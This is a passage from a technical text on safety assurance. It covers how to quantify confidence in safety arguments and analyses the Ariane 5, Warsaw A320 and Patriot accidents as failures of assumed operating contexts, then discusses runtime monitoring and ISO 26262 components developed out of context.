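The numbers come from a model of software testing in the 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby, who admit that the numbers are "plucked from the air". Here Q is "the program is correct" and E is "the program passed its tests". Their assumptions make Q about 98.51 per cent likely before testing. A correct program passes with probability 98.53 per cent, and an incorrect one with probability 33.07 per cent. If the program passes, Q becomes 99.49 per cent likely.

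With logarithms to base 10, Good's measure is log (98.53 ÷ 33.07) = log 2.98, or about 0.47. Keynes's is log (99.49 ÷ 98.51), or about 0.004. Most of the final 99.49 per cent confidence was there before the tests, which only cut the doubt from 1.49 to 0.51 per cent. The model's tests are poor mainly because the method of judging whether each result is right is unreliable. Even after a failed test, the program is 59 per cent likely to be correct.

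Bloomfield and Rushby then add a rule that testing may start only if the specification is clear enough to test against. An incorrect program now passes with probability 13.33 per cent and a correct one with 99.45 per cent, so Good's measure rises to log 7.46, or about 0.87. The final probability that the program is correct rises only from 99.49 to 99.85 per cent, so someone who looked only at that figure might not think the rule worth adding.

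The same reasoning helps in choosing what to test next. After a thousand passes on the bench, another pass is expected and adds very little. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given only the first, but not surprising if Q is also true. For the timer, a run on the backup generator would be more useful than a hundred more runs on the mains.

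Evidence that seems to fit a claim can count against it. Good imagined two possible worlds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each world also has a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. That is about ten times as likely in the second world, so Good's measure for "all ravens are black" is about −1.

These measures apply to Q and to the clauses of C, for which people can collect observations. They are much harder to apply to the implication from C and Q to R, because it is difficult to say what evidence an unnoticed gap in a proof would produce.

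### Combining the doubts

Suppose the tank's assessors are 99 per cent sure of Q, 98 per cent sure of C and 97 per cent sure that C and Q together imply R. If the three judgements are independent, the probability that all three are right is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941

The three claims may not be independent. Staff who trust the timer may stop checking the free space, so a reliable Q could make C less likely. To avoid assuming independence, the assessors can add the doubts to get 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06. The probability that all three claims are right is then at least 0.94, and exactly 0.94 if no two are ever wrong together. R may still be true when one of the three is wrong, so both figures are cautious estimates for R.

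The results are close because the doubts are small. They would be further apart with 80 per cent confidence in each of the three: multiplying the confidences would give 0.51, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 would give 0.40.

The calculation is most useful for deciding where to put more effort. More bench tests that increased confidence in Q from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the product from 0.941 to only 0.950. A second engineer who checked the proof and increased confidence in the implication from 0.97 to 0.99 would raise the product to 0.960.

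Multiplying confidences is less useful in a large safety case. A case with 256 independent items at 0.99 each has a confidence below 0.08, even if it is a good case that has so many items only because it was divided into small steps. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In their 2025 method, the formula depends on why a step has several subclaims. If testing and code analysis independently support the same claim at 95 and 90 per cent, the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent multiply to 0.5 per cent, so the confidence is 99.5 per cent.

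The method changes the result much less when a step has only one subclaim, as substitutions usually do. Confidence in the parent claim is then the product of confidence in the subclaim, a factor for the strength of the inference, and confidence in the side-claim. In the paper's example, these are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, which gives 0.684. For the tank, the result is again 0.941.

The factor for the inference has the weakest basis. If the step is deductive, the factor should be 1, so the 0.97 in the tank example can only express a worry that the proof overlooks something like the siphon. Bench tests and site visits don't produce a figure for that worry. An assessor who writes 0.97 should at least say what kind of oversight would justify the 0.03 reduction.

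Multiplying by the side-claim can also give odd results. In the example with testing and code analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that assessors are only 90 per cent sure that the two are independent. The overall confidence drops to about 89.5 per cent, below the 95 per cent from testing alone. Adding evidence has lowered the confidence because the formula gives no credit for cases in which the side-claim is false. For a substitution step, this amounts to assuming that R always fails when C does.

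### Credit for surviving a broken context

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, replace that assumption with a claim of its own. Their safety case includes a sufficiency claim, that the system is safe if its assumptions hold, and a resilience claim, that it remains safe if they don't. The ordinary rule for combining the two is

P(R) = P(C) × P(R | C) + P(¬C) × P(R | ¬C)

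For the tank, P(R | C) is at least 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.960 if the judgements are independent. If the tank also has a drain below the rim that would prevent an overflow in half the cases where C does not hold, P(R) is at least 0.98 × 0.960 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.951, compared with 0.941 without the drain. The drain adds only one percentage point because C is already 98 per cent likely, and it would add far more at a site where C was doubtful.

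Herd and colleagues use subjective logic for the calculation, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, belief is r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief is s ÷ (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). More observations therefore reduce the uncertainty, even if the proportion supporting the claim stays the same.

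They apply this to a program that must recognise construction signs on a motorway. It recognised 500 of 510 signs, so belief in the sufficiency claim is 0.977, disbelief 0.020 and uncertainty 0.004. The assumptions are that the camera works and that the weather stays within the specification. Nobody had measured either, so they translated "very likely true with high confidence" into an opinion with an expected probability of 0.911. They assumed no knowledge of resilience, so their opinion on it is pure uncertainty, with an expected probability of 0.5. Overall, the expected probability that the program meets its safety requirement is 0.98, with 0.896 as the lower end of a 95 per cent interval.

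The 0.98 is hard to accept. The ordinary rule gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The published result consists of 0.890 belief and 0.092 uncertainty, so reaching 0.98 requires counting almost all of the uncertainty in the program's favour, although nobody knows how the program behaves outside its assumptions. If it always failed there, the answer would be 0.911 × 0.979 = 0.892, slightly below the published lower limit. The separate resilience claim is still a good idea, but a reviewer would do better to use the ordinary rule and see how the answer changes as resilience goes from 0 to 1.

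### Time spent outside the context

"98 per cent for C" can mean that the assessors are 98 per cent sure that C always holds, or that they are sure it holds 98 per cent of the time. In the second case the system will certainly leave its context, and the reviewer needs to know how dangerous the system is outside it.

Suppose a system causes harm at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour inside C and 1 in 100 per hour outside it. It spends one hour in 10,000 outside, which is about 53 minutes a year. The overall rate per hour is

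0.9999 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000011

or about 1.1 in a million. Just over nine-tenths of this comes from those 53 minutes. The overall risk is eleven times what the safety case promises for operation inside C, even though the proof is sound and C holds 99.99 per cent of the time.

| Change | Harm per million hours, from inside C | From outside C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
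| The system is ten times safer inside C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| It spends half as long outside C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| It is ten times safer outside C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A tenfold improvement inside C removes only about 8 per cent of the risk and would probably be expensive. Making the system less dangerous outside C, for example with an automatic shutdown, removes more than 80 per cent. If the overall rate has to stay below 2 in 10 million and nothing makes the system safer outside C, the system can be outside C for at most about one hour in 100,000, or five minutes a year.

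Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula of the same form for the possibility that the safety argument itself is wrong. They multiply the risk if the argument is right by the confidence in it, then add the risk if it is wrong multiplied by the doubt. If the tank's 0.941 were the confidence in a safety case, the remaining 0.059 would probably dominate the estimate in the same way as the 53 minutes. Estimates of harm outside C are usually poor because developers collect most of their data inside it, but even a rough guess can help them decide whether to work on the proof or the context next.

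### The case against numbers

In a 2016 NASA study, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway altered the original authors' examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

One of their counterexamples bears directly on substitution because it involves a side-claim. An argument that a system is safe considers two hazards, and the side-claim is that this list of hazards is complete. With 85 per cent confidence that the list was complete, the method under examination gave 89.46 per cent confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, meaning that hazards were almost certainly missing, confidence in safety fell only to 86.40 per cent.

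Other counterexamples rely on averaging. If one subclaim has 95 per cent confidence and another has 50, the average is 72.5. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts with 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. The average can also be high when nineteen subclaims are strong and one is very weak.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their 2025 method multiplies by confidence in the side-claim. If the two hazard claims together have 90 per cent confidence, confidence in the system is 76.5 per cent when confidence in the list is 85 per cent, and 0.009 per cent when it is 0.01 per cent. They also calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with the objections. A subclaim with very low confidence would fail that review even if the other nineteen were strong. They call the splitting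 example contrived because ten smaller test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large campaign.

The reply works well for the hazard list, and therefore for C in a substitution step, but it is less convincing about averaging. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, so they depend on reviewers to reject it first. Reviewers would certainly reject a subclaim at 5 per cent, but they might not reject one at 70 per cent. The reply also leaves open whether the numbers are right, since none of these calculations shows that about 94 of every hundred systems with 94 per cent confidence turn out to be safe.

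Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it produces. In a survey that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, some practitioners doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a number.

Estimates of confidence can mislead whether they are given in words or numbers. Before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the confusion contributed to the failure. Relying on quantitative risk estimates did harm in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers used them although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from the two cases that numbers should supplement the logical review and the search for objections, mainly to compare arguments and find the weak places in each.

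A substitution step needs separate confidence figures for Q, C and the implication, with a reason for each. A reader who sees only a combined figure of 94 per cent can't tell whether to test the timer, visit the site or check the proof.

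## Accidents in which the context did not hold

In three accidents in the 1990s, engineers relied on a condition that had been true in earlier use but was false when the accident happened. The investigators' published reports are detailed enough to identify the required property R, the substitute property Q and the context C for each accident. The reports don't use these terms, so this division is a reconstruction.

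### Ariane 5 flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number that was too large for the space the software allotted to it.

Ariane 5 measured its position and movement with two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software, which engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of this software aligned the unit before launch. Its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart the countdown after a stop in its last few seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had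 a different launch preparation and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. A larger value caused an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error.

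The engineers had looked for exactly this danger. They found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer was supposed to use at most 80 per cent of its capacity, and because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. In effect, they relied on this substitution:

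- R: no conversion error shuts down a unit during flight.
- Q: only seven variables can cause such an error, four of them have protection, and the conversion of the other three works for any value that fits into 16 bits.
- C: the values of those three variables fit into 16 bits for as long as the software runs.

C and Q together imply R, and all three were true on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and its horizontal bias exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. If the bias is proportional to the velocity, it would have been about 6,500 at the same moment on Ariane 4, or a fifth of the limit. The safety margin was therefore large on Ariane 4, but it depended on that rocket's trajectory.

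The rule that a faulty unit should shut down also relied on a context, namely that the two units would not fail together. If only one stops, the main computer can switch to the other and the rocket still has guidance. That assumption is reasonable for random hardware faults, which the Ariane programme had mainly planned for, but false for a software error, because both units were running the same program on the same flight. A spare unit protects against a failure of Q in one unit, but not against the failure of a context that both share. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened.

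The easiest check would have been to calculate the largest horizontal bias on Ariane 5's planned trajectory and compare it with 32,767. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a supplier who tested the unit against its specification had no reason to try the horizontal bias values that Ariane 5 would produce.

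According to the Board, a ground test would also have exposed the failure. Engineers could have put a real unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. The project simulated many complete flights, but with software models instead of the real units. It had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the test equipment couldn't produce precise enough signals and partly because it considered the units already qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments but thought a less precise test with the real unit would have been better.

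Another remedy was to stop the alignment software at lift-off. This would have made C unnecessary, because the horizontal velocity in flight could not then have affected the software. It was the Board's first recommendation.

The inquiry Board attributed the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 to "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial reference system, but also wrote that the decision to stop the processor was what "finally proved fatal". *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. Someone who blames the software will protect the number conversion that failed, while someone who blames the system engineering will want a person to compare every component's limits with the new rocket's flight. The Board recommended work of both kinds, including a search of all flight software for implicit assumptions about the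 values it receives.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew members died.

An airliner can slow down on the runway with ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift, with thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards, and with wheel brakes. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, calls reverse thrust catastrophic in the air. The A320's computers therefore had to work out whether the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions they used:

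| Device | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing gear legs carry at least 6,300 kg each, or the wheels on both turn at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main legs carry at least 6,300 kg each |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs turn faster than a speed set by the brake computer |

(For the wheel brakes, another passage of the same report gives 72 knots.)

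Let G mean "the aircraft is on the runway" and S "the sensors meet the condition". For the spoilers and reversers, the substitution is then:

- R: the pilots can use the device if and only if G is true.
- Q: the computer unlocks the device if and only if S is true.
- C: S is true if and only if G is true.

The "if and only if" in C combines two implications. S ⇒ G prevents the device from deploying in flight, and G ⇒ S makes it available after landing. At Warsaw, S ⇒ G held, but G ⇒ S failed for nine seconds.

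The zoo turnstile had a similar gap between what the customer wanted and what the computer could detect. In the landing case, G is part of the requirement and S is part of the specification. Jackson (1997) adds in *The meaning of requirements* that a programmer should be able to implement a specification without knowing anything more about the environment. But the link between S and G depends on tyres, water and the way pilots land, so nobody can check it by reading the program.

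Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates Jackson's scheme with a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a parked car might release its handbrake. This error is the opposite of the one at Warsaw, because the signal is present when the fact it stands for is false. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of descriptive assumption a domain hypothesis, which, unlike a law of nature, may not always hold.

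The pilots of flight 2904 knew that earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, and they added speed as their manual advised. At 50 feet they were flying at 159 knots, compared with the 130 that the manual gave for their weight. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. By then the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the landing limit of 10. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register the landing until nine seconds later, 755 metres further on.

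The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg. Before the reversers could unlock, each main leg had to carry 6,300 kg, making a total of 12,600 kg, or about 21 per cent of the weight. If we ignore the nose wheel, the wings could therefore carry at most about 79 per cent at that point, even with the load split equally between the legs. The delay was so long because the high speed kept the wings lifting for longer and the bank put more of the load on the right leg.

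The alternative condition for the spoilers, that both sets of wheels reach 72 knots, didn't help. The aircraft was moving at more than 150 knots over the ground, so wheels rolling normally would have far exceeded that speed, but the left ones had not yet touched down properly. A tyre can also slide on a film of water without turning fast enough. The Commission thinks this effect, called aquaplaning, probably occurred from the beginning. Even after the left leg registered the landing, the wheel brakes took about another four seconds to start working.

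The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. At its average deceleration, it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop, less than half the distance it covered while the spoilers and reversers were locked. Unlocking them earlier might therefore have prevented the accident, though the Commission doesn't claim this, and the tyres would have had little grip while the wings carried most of the weight.

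Engineers could have found the problem beforehand by calculating when both legs would carry 6,300 kg in the most awkward landing the manuals allowed, a fast one in a crosswind on a wet runway. A check of ordinary landings would not have revealed it. After the accident, the manufacturer Aérospatiale confirmed by analysis that the struts could compress far enough only once the aircraft had slowed to about its speed when the left leg registered.

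Making G ⇒ S more reliable is easy if S ⇒ G is allowed to become less reliable. For example, a computer that accepted load on one leg would have unlocked the reversers at Warsaw at the first touch, but it would also let a single faulty switch unlock them in flight. The Commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override instead. The pilots might well have used one, since they selected full reverse about five seconds before the left leg registered load. But an override would also make protection against deployment in flight depend on the pilots' judgement.

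The Commission names the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and adds that the aircraft's design and gaps in the operations manual affected what they did. It considers that the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The textbook instead emphasises that the braking software met its specification but didn't detect a landing. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, rewrote the manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and omissions.

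These accounts are compatible, since the pilots' actions helped make C false and the design relied on C. Blaming the crew doesn't help much in writing such a safety case, because C has to cover the landings pilots actually make, including poor ones.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the attack wounded 97 people and that no Patriot missiles were fired. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government spending and programmes for Congress, examined why the Patriot air-defence battery there had not engaged the Scud.

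According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), once a Patriot battery's radar has detected an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar processes signals only from a limited area around the predicted position, called the range gate. The Army's Patriot office told GAO that the system can't track a Scud if the range gate has shifted by 50 per cent or more.

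The battery's clock counts tenths of a second from the moment the system starts. To get seconds, the computer multiplies the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 goes on forever, as ⅓ does in decimal, so the computer has to cut it off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that it kept 23 binary places, which means that it could store only whole multiples of 1 ÷ 2²³. The exact multiple would be 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, and the computer stored 838,860. Every converted time was therefore too small by a fraction of

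0.8 ÷ 838,860.8 = 1 ÷ 1,048,576 = 2⁻²⁰

or just under one part in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the error is

360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds

GAO lists the error and the resulting shift of the range gate for several running times:

| Hours since start | Error in seconds | Shift in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
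| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres.

Skeel noticed that this error should have been harmless, because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to follow a missile. Suppose the pulses come one second apart after 100 hours. If the computer converts both times in the same way, both are 0.3433 seconds too small, and the errors almost cancel when it subtracts one from the other. But during the Gulf conflict, programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles and added a more accurate conversion. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and they missed some of them, so the errors no longer always cancelled. If the computer subtracts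 an inaccurate earlier time from an accurate later one, it gets 1.3433 seconds instead of 1.

The substitution that the Army relied on can be written as follows:

- R: the range gate stays close enough to the Scud for the radar to track it.
- Q: the error in any converted time is at most one millionth of the time since the system started.
- C: crews restart the system before the error becomes large enough to matter.

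The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they reasonably expected it to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days, and the Scuds they targeted were 2.5 times as fast. The shift is proportional to both target speed and running time, so it is as large for a Scud after 20 hours of running as for a 1,500-mile-an-hour target after 50.

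On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data from which it could have calculated the limit. The data showed a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours, so a shift of 50 per cent would take 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not done this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews didn't run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

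Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud came. By the same arithmetic, its range gate had shifted by 250 per cent, five times the limit. Restarting the system would have removed the shift and taken 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

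A crew that knew the 20-hour figure could have prevented the problem without understanding binary fractions. A long test run might also have revealed it, and the Army ran an endurance test after the war. American commanders could have collected their own data during the war, but they didn't attach recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

People disagree about which fault to call the cause. GAO emphasises the computer's limited precision, and Skeel the incomplete modification. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, names two design faults: the software represented time poorly, and it used time since start-up for a task that needs only the interval between observations. He argues that correcting either would have been enough. He also describes an interceptor that missed, although GAO reports that the battery never engaged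 the Scud. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, an online post summarising an *Aviation Week* article, gives a different explanation: the Scud was flying faster than the limits in the software allowed. Orr's post is second-hand and predates GAO's investigation, which examined the program itself, so GAO's account deserves more weight.

### Unstated, not passed on, or exceeded

The three contexts failed for different reasons, and only the Ariane case fits neatly into one category:

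| Accident | Condition that failed | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | Agreed among the partners, but not passed on |
| Warsaw | Both main legs carry 6,300 kg soon after landing | Apparently not stated as a condition for a safe landing |
| Warsaw | The tailwind is at most 10 knots | Stated and exceeded |
| Dhahran | Crews restart the system within 20 hours | Unstated as a number, then passed on too vaguely to use |

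Partners at several contractual levels of the Ariane 5 project had agreed to leave the variable unprotected. The Board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and says the large amount of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this. Nobody had fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off, so a reviewer who found the assumption would still have had to ask for evidence for it.

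The pilots at Warsaw could have noticed the tailwind, since their instruments showed it. It is harder to blame them for landing with too little weight on the landing gear legs. The Commission mentions no manual that told pilots to get weight on both legs quickly, whereas Lufthansa's manual advised up to 20 knots of extra speed in windshear, and Airbus's allowed 15. The extra speed protects the aircraft in the air, but any that remains at touchdown keeps weight off the legs. A reviewer who compared the windshear procedure with the conditions for deploying the reversers could have seen the conflict.

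The Patriot is hard to classify because, as Ladkin points out, GAO doesn't say whether the system's requirements contained a time limit. If they did, the crew at Dhahran exceeded a stated condition, and somebody had failed to tell them about it. If they didn't, the designers expected the system to run for only a few hours at a time but didn't make that a requirement.

These three accidents were chosen as examples because C was false in each, so they don't show how often contexts fail. Estimating that rate would require a count of the substitution steps in use, including the ones that worked, and no such count exists for these systems. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights. The Ariane Board mentions thousands of problems that the programme's reviews had handled successfully, and it faults the reasoning about only one of the three unprotected variables.

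Accident reports can also make failures of context look too rare. A Patriot battery that ran for 30 hours while no Scud came near it was outside its context, just like the one at Dhahran, but nobody investigated it. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, sees good reason to think that most failures involving software have causes other than a program violating its formal specification. The three accidents are consistent with his view, but they were chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't show that it holds for most failures.

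## Keeping the context true during operation and reuse

The Patriot battery at Dhahran lost track of its target because nobody had switched it off for over 100 hours. A safety case that was correct when a regulator accepted it can become wrong later, even if nobody changes the system. For each condition in C, the operator can make violations impossible, monitor for them, or rely on the condition and check it periodically.

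### Enforcing, monitoring or assuming a condition

Enforcing a condition by design is usually the safest choice. At the tank, an engineer could fit a steel plate with a small hole into the inlet pipe, so that no more than 100 litres a minute can pass. If a contractor later installs a stronger pump, the plate still limits the flow, even if nobody notices the change. It does so only up to a certain pressure, so the engineer still has to know the highest pressure a pump on the site could produce. Enforcement also works only for things the equipment controls, so a speed limiter can keep an automated lorry below 20 metres per second, but no device on the lorry can enforce a condition that the road is free of rain.

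The lorry can instead monitor the rain and fall back to safer behaviour. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes two fallbacks for a vehicle that can no longer meet the requirements of its operational design domain. The vehicle either continues in a degraded mode or carries out a manoeuvre that brings it to a "minimal risk condition", such as standing on the hard shoulder.

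The risk there is lower but not zero, because another vehicle can hit a stationary lorry. False alarms therefore matter too. In the earlier example, time outside C accounted for 1.00 of the 1.10 harms per million hours. A monitor that prevented nine-tenths of that harm would reduce the 1.00 to 0.10. But if it also stopped the vehicle needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and each needless stop had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the false alarms would add 0.10 harms per million hours, as much as the whole risk inside C.

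Assuming a condition takes the least work, and for some conditions, such as firm ground under the tank, it may be the only practical choice. How often staff should check depends on how quickly the condition can fail and how dangerous the system is when it fails. If a condition fails about once in ten years and stays false until the next check, yearly checks leave it false for six months on average before anyone notices, or about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly checks reduce this to 0.4 per cent, and daily checks to 0.014 per cent, which still leaves the system outside C for 1.4 hours in 10,000. In the earlier example, a single hour in 10,000 caused most of the harm, so a condition like that needs enforcement or a monitor.

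### A timing budget for a monitor

A monitor has to notice that C has failed and bring the system to a safe state before harm can occur:

detection time + time to reach a safe state < time to harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fault in the pump's speed control can raise the inflow from 100 to 400 litres a minute in the middle of a run. A normal run leaves 100 litres to spare, and the extra 300 litres a minute use this up in 20 seconds. If the flow stops within 20 seconds of the fault, the tank can't overflow, whenever the fault began. An engineer who considered only a fault at the start of a run, when the tank has 400 litres free, would allow 60 seconds to stop the flow, three times as long as the correct limit.

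A flow meter takes a reading every 5 seconds. The controller closes a valve only after two high readings in a row, so that one stray reading doesn't stop the pump.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| From the fault to the first high reading | 5 s |
| From the first high reading to the second | 5 s |
| The controller sends the command | 1 s |
| The valve closes | 6 s |
| Total | 17 s |

This leaves 3 seconds to spare. If the controller waited for a third high reading, the total would be 22 seconds and the tank could overflow. The same could happen if the valve stiffened with age and took 10 seconds to close. The budget also depends on the faulty pump delivering no more than 400 litres a minute. At 600, the spare 100 litres would fill in only 12 seconds. The limits on the valve's closing time and the faulty pump's flow are therefore new conditions in C, and somebody has to keep them true as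 well.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls the time to harm the "fault tolerant time interval". *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. In a manual for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments compares the interval to "process safety time" in the more general standard IEC 61508, and advises designers to run checks often enough for the chip to reach a safe state within it. The definition covers faults in electrical or electronic systems, so applying it to other departures from C, such as rain, is an analogy.

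Engineers have to divide the interval between detection and reaction, but according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 gives very little guidance on how. The 2024 work adds that engineers commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. For the tank, the event begins when water goes over the rim, but for a car drifting out of its lane, the starting point is much less clear.

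Sometimes a system is at risk as soon as its context stops holding. In the following-distance example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second with a gap of 40.4 metres. If rain reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, a hard stop by the front car can immediately cause a collision. The rear car can slow down gently, at 1 metre per second squared, but it takes more than 2 seconds to become safe again. Faster detection can't eliminate this delay, so the car has to be keeping the larger gap of 58.8 metres before the road gets wet.

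### Conditions that nobody can sense directly

A car can't measure how hard it could brake without braking hard. Its designers might use a rain sensor instead, but that is another substitution:

- the required property is "the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared";
- the substitute property is "the rain sensor reads dry";
- the context is "only rain reduces braking below 4".

Ice, spilled oil or worn brake pads make this context false, even though the sensor works. The same problem occurred at Warsaw, where the aircraft's computers used the load on the landing gear to determine whether it had landed. An author who adds a monitor therefore needs to support the monitor's substitute property, its context and the implication between them separately, as for the original step.

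Learned components make it harder to decide what to monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies runtime monitors to aircraft that land using cameras, finds that the term "operational design domain monitoring" covers a wide range of methods. Some check the state of the vehicle or its surroundings, while others check whether the incoming data resemble the data the model was designed for. These checks can disagree, for example when the weather is within limits but the runway has markings unlike any in the training images. According to the paper, developers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating domain. In that case, they can't list every condition to monitor either.

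At the first level, companies that run fleets of autonomous vehicles often restrict driving to "sunny day" conditions and stop if the weather deteriorates (Diemert, 2026, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*). This simple rule gives no warning of an unfamiliar scene in bright sunshine.

A monitor also has to check the condition the proof assumed. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) criticises existing run-time methods for generally lacking a strong connection to design-time verification results. At the tank, the proof assumes an inflow of at most 100 litres a minute. If the alarm sounds only above 150, the contractor's stronger pump can overflow the tank without setting it off.

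### Components assured out of context

Manufacturers often develop a component before they know which systems will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Conmy and Bate summarise the 2011 edition's guidance in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*. A manufacturer may produce safety evidence without a particular vehicle in mind, provided it clearly defines its assumptions about how and where others will use the component. The integrator, who builds the component into a larger system, then has to show that these assumptions hold in that system.

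The tank's timer counts cycles of the mains supply, so its manufacturer has to assume a certain frequency. The site's generator makes this assumption false during a power cut. Conmy and Bate note that ISO 26262 requires developers to manage such mismatches but doesn't explain how. They propose a procedure in which the integrator first deals with mismatches that require changing the design, because a new design may change the hazards and therefore the rest of the argument. For the tank, this could mean buying a timer with its own quartz clock.

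If the design can stay as it is, the integrator writes a "safety argument contract" to explain why two slightly different claims are still compatible. Here, the reason could be that the tank has room for the extra water from the longer runs on the generator. Conmy and Bate distinguish this document from a design contract, which describes the component's interface.

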